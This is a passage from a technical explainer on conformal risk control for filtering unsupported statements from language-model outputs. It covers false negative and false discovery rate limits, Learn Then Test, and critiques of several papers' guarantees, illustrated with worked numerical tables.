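If no threshold satisfies this, the developer sets t to 0 and the filter keeps everything. (Angelopoulos and colleagues use a setting λ that keeps more as it rises, so t corresponds to 1 − λ.)

Suppose there are 199 calibration responses and the limit is 10%. The denominator is 200, so the losses plus 1 may add up to at most 20, and the losses alone to at most 19. With invented totals, and thresholds restricted to two decimal places, the choice might look like this:

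| Threshold | Sum of the 199 losses | (Sum + 1) ÷ 200 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9.6 | 5.3% | yes |
| 0.50 | 14.2 | 7.6% | yes |
| 0.57 | 18.9 | 9.95% | yes |
| 0.58 | 19.4 | 10.2% | no |
| 0.70 | 31.0 | 16.0% | no |

The developer would choose 0.57. At 0.58 the average loss on the calibration set is 19.4 ÷ 199, or 9.7%, which is within the limit, but the loss on new responses tends to be slightly higher because the developer picked the threshold to suit the calibration set.

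### Why the limit holds

The proof compares the chosen threshold, t̂, with one that the developer could find only by also knowing the new response's labels. The new response's loss is Lₙ₊₁(t).

1. Let t* be the largest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. Such a threshold exists because a threshold of 0 removes nothing and gives a loss of 0 for every response.
2. The new response's loss is at most 1. Putting 1 in its place can only raise the average, so any threshold that passes the developer's test also keeps the average of all n + 1 losses within α. Therefore t̂ ≤ t*. This is also true if no threshold passed the test, since t̂ is then 0.
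3. Losses never fall as the threshold rises, so Lₙ₊₁(t̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(t*).
4. The value of t* depends on the n + 1 loss curves but not on which of them belongs to the new response. Under exchangeability, each curve is equally likely to be the new one. The expected value of Lₙ₊₁(t*), given the set of curves, is therefore the average of all n + 1 losses at t*, which is at most α by step 1.
5. Step 4 holds for every possible set of curves, so it also holds on average over them. Combined with step 3, it gives E[Lₙ₊₁(t̂)] ≤ α.

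The "+1" in the formula comes from step 2. The loss of the new response is unknown, so the formula uses its maximum, 1, which occurs when the filter removes every supported statement. For a loss with a maximum of B, the formula would add B instead.

This caution keeps the FNR only slightly below the limit when the calibration set is reasonably large. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) if the responses are independent and no single threshold has a positive probability of equalling a score. With 199 responses and a 10% limit, the expected FNR would be between 9% and 10%. It may fall below 9% if a language model states its confidence in round numbers, because many statements then share a score and the filter has to keep or remove them together.

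### Small calibration sets

The table below shows how much loss the formula allows at a limit of 10%.

| Calibration responses | Largest permitted sum of losses | Largest permitted average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 49 | 4 | 8.2% |
| 99 | 9 | 9.1% |
| 199 | 19 | 9.5% |
| 999 | 99 | 9.9% |

With eight responses, the added 1 alone gives 1/9, or 11%, which is above the 10% limit, so no threshold qualifies and the filter keeps everything. With nine, the filter may not remove any supported statement in the calibration set. The threshold is then the lowest score of any supported statement in the nine responses, so one supported statement with a very low score can make the filter almost useless. A 5% limit needs at least 19 labeled responses, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

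This is the reverse of the limit on whole-response error, where too few examples force the filter to remove everything.

### Responses with no supported statements

Responses with no supported statements have a loss of zero at every threshold. In *CARE*, a system for checking medical summaries, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention for documents with no omissions to find. They point out that the resulting limit applies to the average loss over the whole population of documents.

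These zeros let the filter remove a larger share of the supported statements in other responses. If 80 of the 199 calibration responses have no supported statements, the other 119 can account for the entire permitted total of 19. The filter could then remove an average of 16% of the supported statements in those 119 responses and still meet the 10% limit overall.

A developer who finds this too lenient can calibrate on the 119 responses alone. Their losses may sum to at most 11, an average of 9.2%. If responses are independent, the 10% limit then applies to new responses that contain at least one supported statement. These responses don't have to be identified in advance, because the filter uses the same threshold for all new responses. Responses without supported statements shouldn't be assigned a loss of 1, because if they made up more than a tenth of all responses, even a threshold that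 kept every statement would exceed the limit.

### Three versions of the limit

Developers can also pool the supported statements from all responses, or ask for a limit that holds with high probability over calibration sets. Each version gives a different promise and makes different assumptions:

| Version | Promise | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average over responses | The expected share of a new response's supported statements that the filter removes is at most α | Responses are exchangeable; statements in the same response can depend on each other in any way |
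| Pool all supported statements | The filter removes a new supported statement with probability at most α | Individual supported statements are exchangeable, including those from the same response |
| High probability | For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, the filter's FNR is at most α | Responses are independent draws from one source; statements in the same response can depend on each other in any way |

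The pooled version is the simplest to compute. The developer collects the scores of all m supported statements in the calibration set and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is α(m + 1) rounded down. With 999 supported statements and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 100th smallest score. This method applies class-conditional conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within each true class. Angelopoulos and Bates state its guarantee for independent data points, but statements from the same response are rarely independent.

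Suppose, as an extreme case, that all supported statements in a response share one score, and that the calibration set has five responses with 20 supported statements each. The rule picks the 10th smallest of the 100 scores, which is the score of the lowest-scoring response. A new response has a one in six chance of scoring lower than that, in which case the filter removes all its supported statements. The chance of removal is 16.7% instead of 10%. The rule that averages over responses would keep every statement, because five responses are too few. The excess shrinks as the number of calibration responses grows, but adding more statements per response does not reduce it.

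Pooling also gives long responses more weight. If half of all responses have two supported statements each and the other half have 18, a filter that removes 50% of the supported statements from the short responses and 5% from the long ones has a pooled removal rate of 9.5%, but its average rate per response is 27.5%.

The dependence problem disappears when each response contributes only one score. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a single quantile of such scores to detect hallucinations in short answers to questions. It calibrates only on hallucinated answers, one per question, so the limit applies to the share of hallucinations missed. A developer with longer responses could draw one supported statement at random from each and take the quantile of those statements' scores. The chance of removing a statement drawn this way equals the expected share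 of a response's supported statements that are removed, so the guarantee is the same as when averaging over responses, but most of the labels go unused.

Conformal risk control can also limit the pooled rate while treating each response as one unit. The loss for a response is the number of supported statements removed minus α times the number it contains, and the developer requires the expected loss to be at most zero. If no response has more than M supported statements, the loss is at most (1 − α)M, which replaces the 1 in the formula. For a 10% limit and at most 20 supported statements per response, this correction is 18 statements. With 1,592 supported statements in the calibration set, the filter could remove up to 141 of them, compared with 159 without the correction.

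### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) developed the high-probability version in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They call a prediction set risk-controlling if its expected loss is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. They suggest a typical δ of 10%.

At each threshold, the developer computes the average loss on the calibration set and adds a margin, which gives an upper bound on the true FNR that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer then raises the threshold from zero for as long as the bound stays below α. Checking many thresholds does not multiply the chance of error, because the true FNR never falls as the threshold rises. The final FNR can exceed α only if the developer passed the point where the true FNR reaches α, which requires the bound to have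 been too low at that point. This happens with probability at most δ.

The margin depends on the statistical inequality used to calculate it. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n). For 199 responses and δ = 10%, this is 7.6 percentage points, so the average loss must be below 2.4% and the losses must sum to less than 4.8. The tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows a sum of 12. Conformal risk control allows 19 because it guarantees the limit only on average.

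Neither of these bounds accounts for how much losses vary between responses. Bates and colleagues recommend a third, the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, for losses that are fractions. It gives a smaller margin when most responses have similar losses, because a modest sample then gives a more accurate estimate of the average.

In their simulations, bringing the bound within a tenth of the true risk took about 1,000 calibration points at a limit of 10%, a few thousand at 1%, and about 10,000 at 0.1%. In an experiment on protein structures, they had only 35 calibration points and described the exact bounds as "hopelessly conservative". They used a normal approximation instead, which has no guarantee for small samples.

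### Labelling objects in photographs

Teaching examples of FNR control usually involve images. Angelopoulos and colleagues used Microsoft's COCO dataset of everyday scenes, in which a photograph may contain objects from any of 80 categories. A neural network scores every category for each photograph, and the system reports the categories that score above a threshold. The objects in the photograph correspond to the supported statements.

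They calibrated on 4,000 photographs with a 10% limit on the false negative rate (FNR), tested on another 1,000, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average FNR was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Because the average is so close to the limit, nearly half of the splits probably exceeded 10%, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average. Some of the variation comes from the test photographs, so the standard deviation overstates how much the true FNR differed between calibration sets.

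A second experiment is closer to filtering text because its units depend strongly on each other. The system had to mark polyp pixels in images of the gut, where neighbouring pixels are usually both inside a polyp or both outside it. With 1,000 calibration images and the same 10% limit, the FNR averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. The dependence between pixels did not invalidate the limit because each image counted as one example.

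Bates and colleagues also used the COCO photographs to compare an FNR limit with a stricter requirement, that in 90% of photographs the system report every object present. The stricter requirement led to longer lists of categories. The equivalent for a filter would be to keep every supported statement in 90% of responses, which would take a lower threshold and let more unsupported statements through.

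### Keeping the important sentences of a document

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* applied a similar limit to text in 2025. Its method shortens a document by deleting sentences. Important sentences take the place of supported statements, and the scores estimate importance instead of entailment. The user sets β and α, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, a summary retains at least a share β of the important sentences.

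To calibrate, the method finds the highest threshold for each document that keeps at least a share β of the important sentences. If the eight supported statements in the ten-statement example were important sentences and β were 80%, the summary would need to keep seven of them, so the document's threshold would be 0.62. The filter then uses the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the thresholds from the n calibration documents. With 100 documents and α = 20%, this is the 20th smallest.

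This guarantee differs from an FNR limit. With α = 20% and β = 80%, the method could remove a fifth of the important sentences from successful summaries and all of them from the rest, for an FNR of 36%. Conversely, an FNR limit of 10% allows up to half of all responses to lose a fifth of their supported statements. A developer who cares about badly damaged responses may prefer the two-number guarantee, since the FNR is the same whether one response loses all its supported statements or ten responses each lose a tenth.

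The study calibrated on 100 documents from each of several datasets, which covered company earnings calls, Chinese customer-service conversations, news articles, scientific papers (in full and in a shortened version) and conversations between doctors and patients. Only the earnings calls and customer-service conversations came with labels for individual sentences. For the others, the study matched sentences to existing summaries by similarity or had GPT-4o mini label them.

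The success rates for earnings calls were close to their targets, even with few calibration documents. The figures below are for β = 80% and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Target success rate | 25 calibration documents | 50 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% (9) | 61% (7) | 61% (5) |
| 80% | 81% (8) | 81% (5) | 80% (4) |
| 90% | 92% (5) | 90% (4) | 90% (3) |
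| 95% | 96% (4) | 96% (3) | 95% (2) |

The summaries were still long. With a target of 80% for both numbers, the method using Gemini's scores deleted 37% of the sentences in earnings calls and 49% in customer-service conversations, but only 14% in medical conversations, where 81% of sentences were labeled important. With scores from Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, it deleted 13% of the sentences in earnings calls under the same guarantee.

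Prompting alone was less reliable. When, in the study, GPT-4o mini was asked to write summaries of the earnings calls that kept a given share of the important information, only 55 to 70% of the summaries did so, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

Bedi and colleagues address omissions in summaries that a language model writes in its own words. *CARE* leaves the summary unchanged and shows a clinician the source sentences that appear to be important and missing from it. The loss is the share of true omissions that *CARE* fails to show. They set a limit of 15% on this loss, to hold with 95% confidence, which requires at least 19 calibration documents. Conformal risk control would need only six, but it would guarantee the limit only on average.

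Across five datasets, the average loss ranged from 2.0% to 10.4%, below the 15% limit. Bedi and colleagues attribute this gap to the high-probability guarantee. The lowest average came from chest X-ray reports, which had fewer than one omission each on average, so many of them probably had a loss of zero. For the three datasets with the longest documents, *CARE* had to show clinicians 62 to 72% of the source sentences to meet the limit.

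They also tested adding another filter after calibration. They first chose an importance threshold that met the 15% limit, then used a second, uncalibrated threshold to hide any sentence that the summary seemed to cover already. The loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the limit on every dataset. A text filter would have the same problem if the developer calibrated the entailment threshold and then added, say, a rule that deletes statements with mismatched numbers. The calibration has to include every step that can remove a supported statement.

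*CARE* avoids this by calibrating both thresholds together. Selecting sentences by importance alone also met the limit, but it showed clinicians 1.1 to 2.3 times as many sentences, because it included important ones that the summary already covered.

### Unsupported statements do not affect the threshold

An FNR limit does not bound how many unsupported statements remain after filtering. The formula uses only the scores of supported statements, so adding any number of unsupported ones to the calibration responses would leave the threshold unchanged.

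Suppose a filter keeps 90% of supported statements and 40% of unsupported ones. If 80 of every 100 statements are supported, it keeps 72 supported and 8 unsupported statements, so 10% of its output is unsupported. If only 40 of every 100 are supported, it keeps 36 supported and 24 unsupported statements, so 40% of its output is unsupported. The pooled share of supported statements removed is 10% in both cases.

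The effect can be large. In the earnings calls, about 10% of sentences were important and the method kept 63% of all sentences, so more than four fifths of the sentences it kept were unimportant. A developer who wants few unsupported statements in the output has to limit the false discovery rate (FDR) directly. The formula above cannot do this because the FDR can rise or fall as the threshold increases.

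## Limiting the share of kept statements that are unsupported

Suppose a response contains three statements, and only the highest-scoring one is unsupported. If the filter keeps all three, a third of what it keeps is unsupported. Raising the threshold to remove the lowest-scoring statement increases that share to a half, and removing the next one increases it to 1. The share falls to zero only when the filter removes all three.

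The false discovery rate (FDR) can rise in this way because its denominator, the number of statements kept, shrinks as the threshold rises. If every response contained only one statement, this could not happen, and conformal risk control would work for the FDR too.

### How conformal risk control fails

For the FDR, a higher threshold is the cautious choice. A developer would therefore turn the earlier rule around and pick the lowest threshold t at which

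(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(t) is now the unsupported share of the statements kept from calibration response i. The proof for the FNR compared the chosen threshold with one based on all n + 1 responses, and used the fact that the more cautious of the two cannot give the new response a higher loss. Here it can. If the new response is the one above, and the more cautious threshold keeps two of its statements instead of three, the loss rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

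Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can then exceed its limit by almost any amount. In their counterexample, the strictest threshold always has a loss of 0. At every other threshold, each response's loss is 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, independently of its loss at the other thresholds. These other thresholds are equally good, but if there are enough of them, one will have a low average loss on the calibration set by chance, and the rule will select it.

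In an example with 20 calibration responses and a limit of 20% on the expected loss, each loss has a 50% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. A threshold passes if at most three of its 20 losses are 1, which has a probability of 0.13%. With 100 thresholds to choose from, the expected loss on a new response is 6%, which is within the limit, but it rises to 36% with 1,000 thresholds and 50% with 10,000. If the losses were 1 in 99% of cases, enough thresholds would push the expected loss close to 99%.

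The unsupported share varies less erratically in a real filter than in the counterexample. For a ten-statement response, it can change at most ten times as the threshold rises, and neighbouring thresholds mostly keep the same statements. The counterexample therefore rules out a general proof, but it does not show how far a text filter would exceed its limit. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) simulated other losses that rise and fall, and the ordinary rule exceeded its limit on those as well.

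### Using the worst loss at any stricter threshold

The simplest repair is to change the loss. For each calibration response, the developer replaces the loss at a given threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. For the ten-statement example used earlier, this gives:

| Threshold | Unsupported share of kept statements | Largest share at this or any stricter threshold |
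|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.88 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.92 | 0% | 0% |

The adjusted loss never rises with the threshold, so the ordinary rule keeps the expected adjusted loss within the limit. The real loss is never larger than the adjusted loss, so the FDR is also within the limit. This guarantee is exact for any number of calibration responses and requires only that the responses are exchangeable.

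This method can be much too strict, because a single badly ranked statement can greatly increase the adjusted loss. In the three-statement example, the adjusted loss is 1 until the filter removes the top statement. Now suppose that every response has 20 statements, and that 12% of responses contain one unsupported statement, which has the highest score. The FDR without any filtering is 12% × 1/20, or 0.6%. The average adjusted loss is 12%, so a developer with a 10% limit would have to raise the threshold and delete correct text, even though the FDR is already well below the limit. Even so, this method is never stricter than a limit on whole-response error.

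A less conservative variant averages the losses over responses first and then takes the largest average at any stricter threshold. This adjustment is usually small because averages over hundreds of responses fluctuate much less than the loss for one response. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the variant meets the limit as the calibration set grows without bound, but they did not know whether it does so for a calibration set of fixed size.

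### Learn Then Test

Another approach keeps the loss as it is and tests each threshold separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that works for any loss between 0 and 1, however it changes with the threshold. For a filter, the steps are:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, choose a grid of candidate thresholds, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
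2. For each threshold, set up the null hypothesis that its true FDR is above the limit α.
3. Compute a p-value for each null hypothesis from the average unsupported share on the calibration set. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value of u or less must be at most u.
4. Reject null hypotheses using a procedure that keeps the chance of even one wrong rejection at or below δ. A threshold passes if its null hypothesis is rejected.
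5. Use the lowest threshold that passes, since it keeps the most statements. If none passes, remove everything.

With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, every threshold that passes has a true FDR of at most α. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even by comparing their results on the same calibration data. Like the high-probability limit on the FNR, this guarantee requires independent responses.

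The p-value can come from Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the simplest margin for the FNR. *Learn Then Test* can use several such inequalities, and *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the plain version:

p = exp(−2n(α − observed)²),

where "observed" is the average unsupported share on the calibration set and n counts responses, not statements. If this average is above α, the p-value is 1.

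Suppose there are 500 calibration responses, α is 10% and δ is 0.05. For a threshold with an observed share of 5%, the exponent is −2 × 500 × 0.05², or −2.5, and the p-value is 0.082. This is above δ, so the threshold fails, although its observed share is only half the limit. For an observed share of 4%, the exponent is −3.6 and the p-value is 0.027, so the threshold passes. The highest observed share that passes is about 4.5%. With 2,000 responses it would be 7.3%. With fewer than 150, no threshold could pass, even with an observed share of 0%.

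### The order of the tests

Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a bad threshold, so running a hundred of them separately would make at least one mistake fairly likely. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each p-value must be at most 0.0005. In the example, this lowers the highest observed share of unsupported statements that passes from 4.5% to 1.3%. With 1,000 thresholds, that share falls to 0.05%.

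Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The developer sets an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can pass a threshold whose true FDR is above the limit only if it passes the first such threshold in the order, because a failure there would end the testing. The chance of passing that first one is at most δ, so the chance of passing any of them is also at most δ, however many thresholds are in the sequence.

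The order has to be fixed without looking at the calibration data. Any order chosen this way is valid, but a poor one may stop too soon. Starting from the strictest threshold makes sense for the FDR, because an almost empty output has a low FDR. The table below uses invented shares, again with 500 responses, a 10% limit and δ = 0.05:

| Threshold | Observed unsupported share | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
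| 0.95 | 1.2% | < 0.001 | passes |
| 0.90 | 3.1% | 0.009 | passes |
| 0.85 | 4.0% | 0.027 | passes |
| 0.80 | 5.0% | 0.082 | fails, testing stops |
| 0.75 | 4.4% | 0.043 | not tested |
| 0.70 | 6.3% | 0.254 | not tested |

The developer would use 0.85. A threshold of 0.75 would have passed on its own and kept more text, but testing stops before reaching it. A variant that starts at several places in the order can get past a threshold that fails, but it must divide δ by the number of starting points. With two starting points, the p-value of 0.027 at 0.85 would be too high to pass.

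Angelopoulos and colleagues tried several of these procedures on the COCO photographs, with 4,000 calibration images, 1,001 thresholds and a limit of 20% on the share of reported objects that are not in the photograph. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing did much better than Bonferroni. They also tried bounds that hold at every threshold at once, but these performed poorly because they guarantee more than the task requires.

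### Tighter bounds and yes-or-no losses

The plain Hoeffding formula is easy to calculate but more conservative than necessary when the limit is low. It allows for losses that vary as much as a fair coin flip, but a loss between 0 and 1 with an average near 10% cannot vary that much.

When each response's loss is either 0 or 1, the p-value can be calculated exactly. If the true error rate were α, the number of errors among n independent responses would follow a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability that this number is at most the number observed. With 25 errors in 500 responses and a limit of 10%, the p-value is about 0.00004, compared with 0.082 from the plain Hoeffding formula. At δ = 0.05, up to 38 errors (7.6%) would pass.

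The exact test suits whole-response error and systems that accept or reject whole answers. It doesn't apply directly to the FDR fraction, which can take values between 0 and 1, such as 1/7. As with the FNR, a developer could still use the test by drawing one kept statement at random from each response and ignoring the other labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues instead use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works when losses are fractions. It is the smaller of two p-values. One comes from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality. The other is the binomial probability, calculated with the total loss rounded up to a whole number and then multiplied by e (about 2.72). In the example with 500 responses, this bound raises the highest observed share that passes from 4.5% to about 7%. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, so there is little reason to use the plain formula except for teaching.

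### Stability of the chosen threshold

Three papers from 2026 examine what can replace conformal risk control's assumption that the loss moves in one direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses stability, meaning how little the result depends on any single response.

If we had labels for all n + 1 responses, we could compute two average losses. For the first, we would leave out each response in turn, calibrate on the others, and measure the loss on the one left out. For the second, we would calibrate once on all n + 1 responses and measure the loss on each. The calibration rule is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. Under exchangeability, the first average has the same expected value as the loss on a new response. So if a β-stable rule keeps the second average at or below α − β, the expected loss on a new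 response is at most α. For a loss that moves in one direction, the "+1" in the ordinary rule makes β zero, and the earlier guarantee follows.

The gap is large when the curve of average loss comes close to the limit at two thresholds that are far apart, because one response can determine which one the rule selects. If the loss is smooth and the curve crosses the limit only once, and steeply enough, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

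Nobody knows β in advance, so Angelopoulos estimates it with the bootstrap. He draws n + 1 responses from the calibration set with replacement, carries out the leave-one-out comparison, repeats both steps many times and averages the results. Nobody has yet proved that this estimate is reliable, so a limit that depends on it is not fully guaranteed. Angelopoulos also proves a bound for a fixed grid of thresholds that does not require estimating β. However, with 500 responses and 101 thresholds, this bound allows the FDR to exceed the limit by up to 10.5 percentage points, which makes it useless for a limit of 10%.

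The estimates are much smaller. In a test on the polyp images, where the FDR was the share of marked pixels outside the polyp, the estimate of β from 500 calibration images was about 0.00007. The results with and without the correction overlapped almost entirely, while *Learn Then Test* was more conservative. These findings may not carry over to text. An image has many thousands of pixels, so the share of marked pixels outside the polyp changes smoothly with the threshold, but deleting one statement from a short answer can change its unsupported share by 10 percentage points or more. A developer would have to estimate β on the filter's own calibration set.

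Prinster and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and lower it only as long as every threshold along the way meets the limit. The ordinary rule takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit, even if the average loss is above the limit at some stricter threshold. Their rule is essentially the variant that takes the worst average over stricter thresholds, which had lacked a guarantee at fixed sample sizes. They provide one, provided that the losses are smooth and that swapping one calibration response for another has little effect. Its threshold is always at least as strict as the one from Angelopoulos's rule, but the stability condition is generally easier to satisfy. In medical question answering, they report that the method held the FDR closer to its limit than existing methods did and kept more of the correct claims.

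### A correction for the size of the grid

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, avoid stability altogether and limit the damage that luck can do. The counterexample depends on having many thresholds and few responses. If the grid has m thresholds and the n calibration responses are independent, the ordinary rule can exceed its limit by at most

D = √(ln(2m) ÷ 2n) + 1 ÷ (2√(2n ln(2m))).

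The developer subtracts D from α and applies the ordinary rule with this lowered limit, which keeps the expected loss at or below α. The strictest threshold must have an expected loss no higher than the lowered limit, and a threshold that removes every statement always meets this condition.

With 100 thresholds, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 responses, 2.5 for 5,000 and 1.8 for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds adds only 0.4 points at 1,000 responses. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the ordinary rule can overshoot by an amount that scales as √(ln m ÷ n), just as D does, so a better proof could improve only the constants. Their result covers only this rule, and another procedure might do better.

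The main experiment used an object detector on COCO images, with a loss that combined missed objects and a penalty for reporting too many. The limit on the loss was 33%, with 2,500 calibration images and 3,000 random splits. The ordinary rule exceeded the limit on the test images in about 48% of splits, compared with 2% for the worst-loss method and 1% for the grid correction. The 48% is unsurprising, since the average loss was close to 33%. The experiment is better evidence of how much the more cautious methods lengthen the list of reported objects. The ordinary rule reported 5.1 objects per image, the grid correction 8.7 and the worst-loss method 12.6. The theorem probably did not apply to the grid correction here, because even the safest setting had a loss of about 32%, above the lowered limit of about 29%.

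The methods differ greatly in how much they demand of a modest calibration set. The following figures are calculated for 500 responses, 100 thresholds and a 10% limit on the FDR, with δ = 0.05 where it applies:

| Method | Highest calibration average that passes | Guarantee for the FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal risk control | 9.8% | none without further conditions |
| Worst loss at any stricter threshold | 9.8% of the adjusted loss | on average over calibration sets |
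| Ordinary rule with grid correction | 1.8% | on average over calibration sets |
| Learn Then Test, Bonferroni, plain Hoeffding | 1.3% | for 95% of calibration sets |
| Learn Then Test, fixed order, plain Hoeffding | 4.5% | for 95% of calibration sets |
| Learn Then Test, fixed order, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 7% | for 95% of calibration sets |

*Learn Then Test* can also guarantee a limit on the average FDR. If the developer tests for an FDR of 9% with δ = 1%, the FDR exceeds 9% for at most 1% of calibration sets. Even if it were 100% for all of those, they would add at most 1 point to the average, which would stay within 10%. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound and a fixed order, thresholds pass with an observed share of unsupported statements of up to about 5.5%, three times what the grid correction allows. For a filter with a few hundred labelled responses, *Learn Then Test* still looks like the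 better choice, unless the FDR curve has a bump that stops the tests early.

### Extracting medical facts

Some papers claim an FDR guarantee for their filters without dealing with any of this. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses language models to extract items such as drug names, conditions and findings from medical documents. Its filter scores each item by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the item's tokens, and sends low-scoring items to a human reviewer.

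They first tested GPT-4.1 on 1,000 drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GPT-5-mini judged each item against the label, and 97.7% of the 110,664 scored items were fully supported. With one threshold for all sections and a 5% limit on the unsupported share of kept items, no filtering was needed. With a separate threshold for each section, the filter rejected 59.8% of items about drug interactions, 41.5% of items about contraindications and every item about use in children, but almost none in the other sections.

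For 100 chest X-ray reports, the labels came from physicians' annotations, and an item had to match an annotation exactly. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted items about equally well, but their scores were not equally useful:

| Limit on the FDR | GPT-4.1: items rejected | GPT-4.1: accepted items that were wrong | Llama 4 Maverick: items rejected | Llama 4 Maverick: accepted items that were wrong |
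|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| 10% | 59.3% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 41.7% | 15.1% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| 20% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |

At a limit of 10%, GPT-4.1's filter rejected three times as many items as Llama's. The error rate among the kept items was above the limit for both models.

The stated guarantee has no valid proof. Shrestha and Kim cite Bates and colleagues on risk-controlling prediction sets and wrongly describe the FDR as a monotone loss. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the observed FDR on the calibration set is at most α. This omits the safety margin that Bates and colleagues add to the observed loss, so the method would lack their guarantee even for a monotone loss.

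Their FDR is also a pooled ratio over items, and they randomly split items rather than documents. Items from one X-ray report can therefore appear in both halves, which makes the test easier than filtering a new report. The limits in the left column are targets rather than guarantees, but the rejection rates are still a useful measure of how well each model's scores separate correct items from incorrect ones.

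### IntroConformal

In *IntroConformal* (September 2026), Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas address this problem for image descriptions written by vision-language models, where the image takes the place of the source text. Their filter splits a description into claims and asks the model that wrote it whether each claim is true of the image. A claim's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They also tried a score based on how much the model's internal representation of a claim changes between its middle and late layers, but it separated true from false claims only slightly better than chance.

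They use the same FDR as here and note that removing a correct claim can raise it. They call their method conformal risk control, but they calibrate it using *Learn Then Test* with the plain Hoeffding bound and a Bonferroni correction.

The correction is large because the paper treats every distinct score in the calibration set as a candidate threshold. With 400 images and up to 50 claims each, there could be 20,000 candidates. The paper tests each one against a 10% limit at δ = 0.1, then calculates that the limit guaranteed for all of them together is 17%. A 10% guarantee is impossible under its bounds, because the margin alone is 12.4 points. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound would have allowed a 10% guarantee for thresholds with an observed unsupported share of up to about 3.5%. Fixed-sequence testing on a preset grid would have needed no correction.

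The proof has a small gap. The Bonferroni correction requires candidates that are fixed in advance, but here they come from the calibration data. This is probably easy to repair, since each candidate comes from one image and the other 399 are independent of it. Apart from that, the argument works for an FDR that rises and falls, and the 17% figure is fair.

On 100 test images from COCO, the observed FDR with the yes-or-no score was 3.6% to 6.5% across five models. The filter removed every claim from 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 23% of Phi-3.5-Vision's, 13% of Llama 3.2 Vision's and none of the two Qwen models'. An earlier filter, which scored claims with CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, removed every claim from 30% to 65% of the descriptions. The results were less consistent on other tasks. For captions of birds, cars and dogs, filtering with the yes-or-no score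 removed every claim from 78% of LLaVA-1.5's responses but only 8% of Phi-3.5-Vision's.

When LLaVA-1.5 described scanned invoices and the filter used token probabilities as scores, the FDR was 7.0%, well within the guarantee. But the filter had removed every claim from 92 of the 100 responses, and each of these counted as having an error rate of zero. In the other eight, an average of about 88% of the claims it kept were false.

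## Requiring that no unsupported statement remains

A filter can meet a 10% limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) and still leave an error in every response, for example if it keeps ten statements from each response and exactly one of them is unsupported. A reader who relies on the whole answer may want a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, every statement the filter keeps is supported. This limits the rate of whole-response error to α.

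This requirement also limits the FDR to α. The unsupported share of a response is zero if every kept statement is supported or the filter keeps nothing, and at most 1 otherwise. The average share therefore cannot exceed the proportion of filtered responses that contain an unsupported statement.

The reverse bound is much weaker. If the filter never keeps more than K statements, then at least 1/K of the statements in any response with an error are unsupported, so the whole-response error rate is at most K times the FDR. For responses of up to ten statements, a developer would have to hold the FDR to 1% to be sure that no more than 10% of responses contain an error.

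Whole-response error is still easier to control than the FDR, because raising the threshold can remove unsupported statements from a response but never add them. Once the threshold exceeds the score of the response's highest-scoring unsupported statement, none remain.

The highest-scoring unsupported statement in a response determines how strict the filter must be, however well the scores rank the other statements. Removing every unsupported statement is therefore harder in long responses, which tend to contain more of them. If each unsupported statement had an independent 2% chance of scoring above 0.95, the chance of at least one such score would be about 10% in a response with five unsupported statements and 33% in a response with 20.

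### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto call their 2024 method conformal factuality. Their theory covers any procedure that makes an answer less specific as a threshold rises, such as deleting statements. In their notation, E(y) is the set of texts that entail an output y, so y is correct exactly when E(y) contains the reference text y*.

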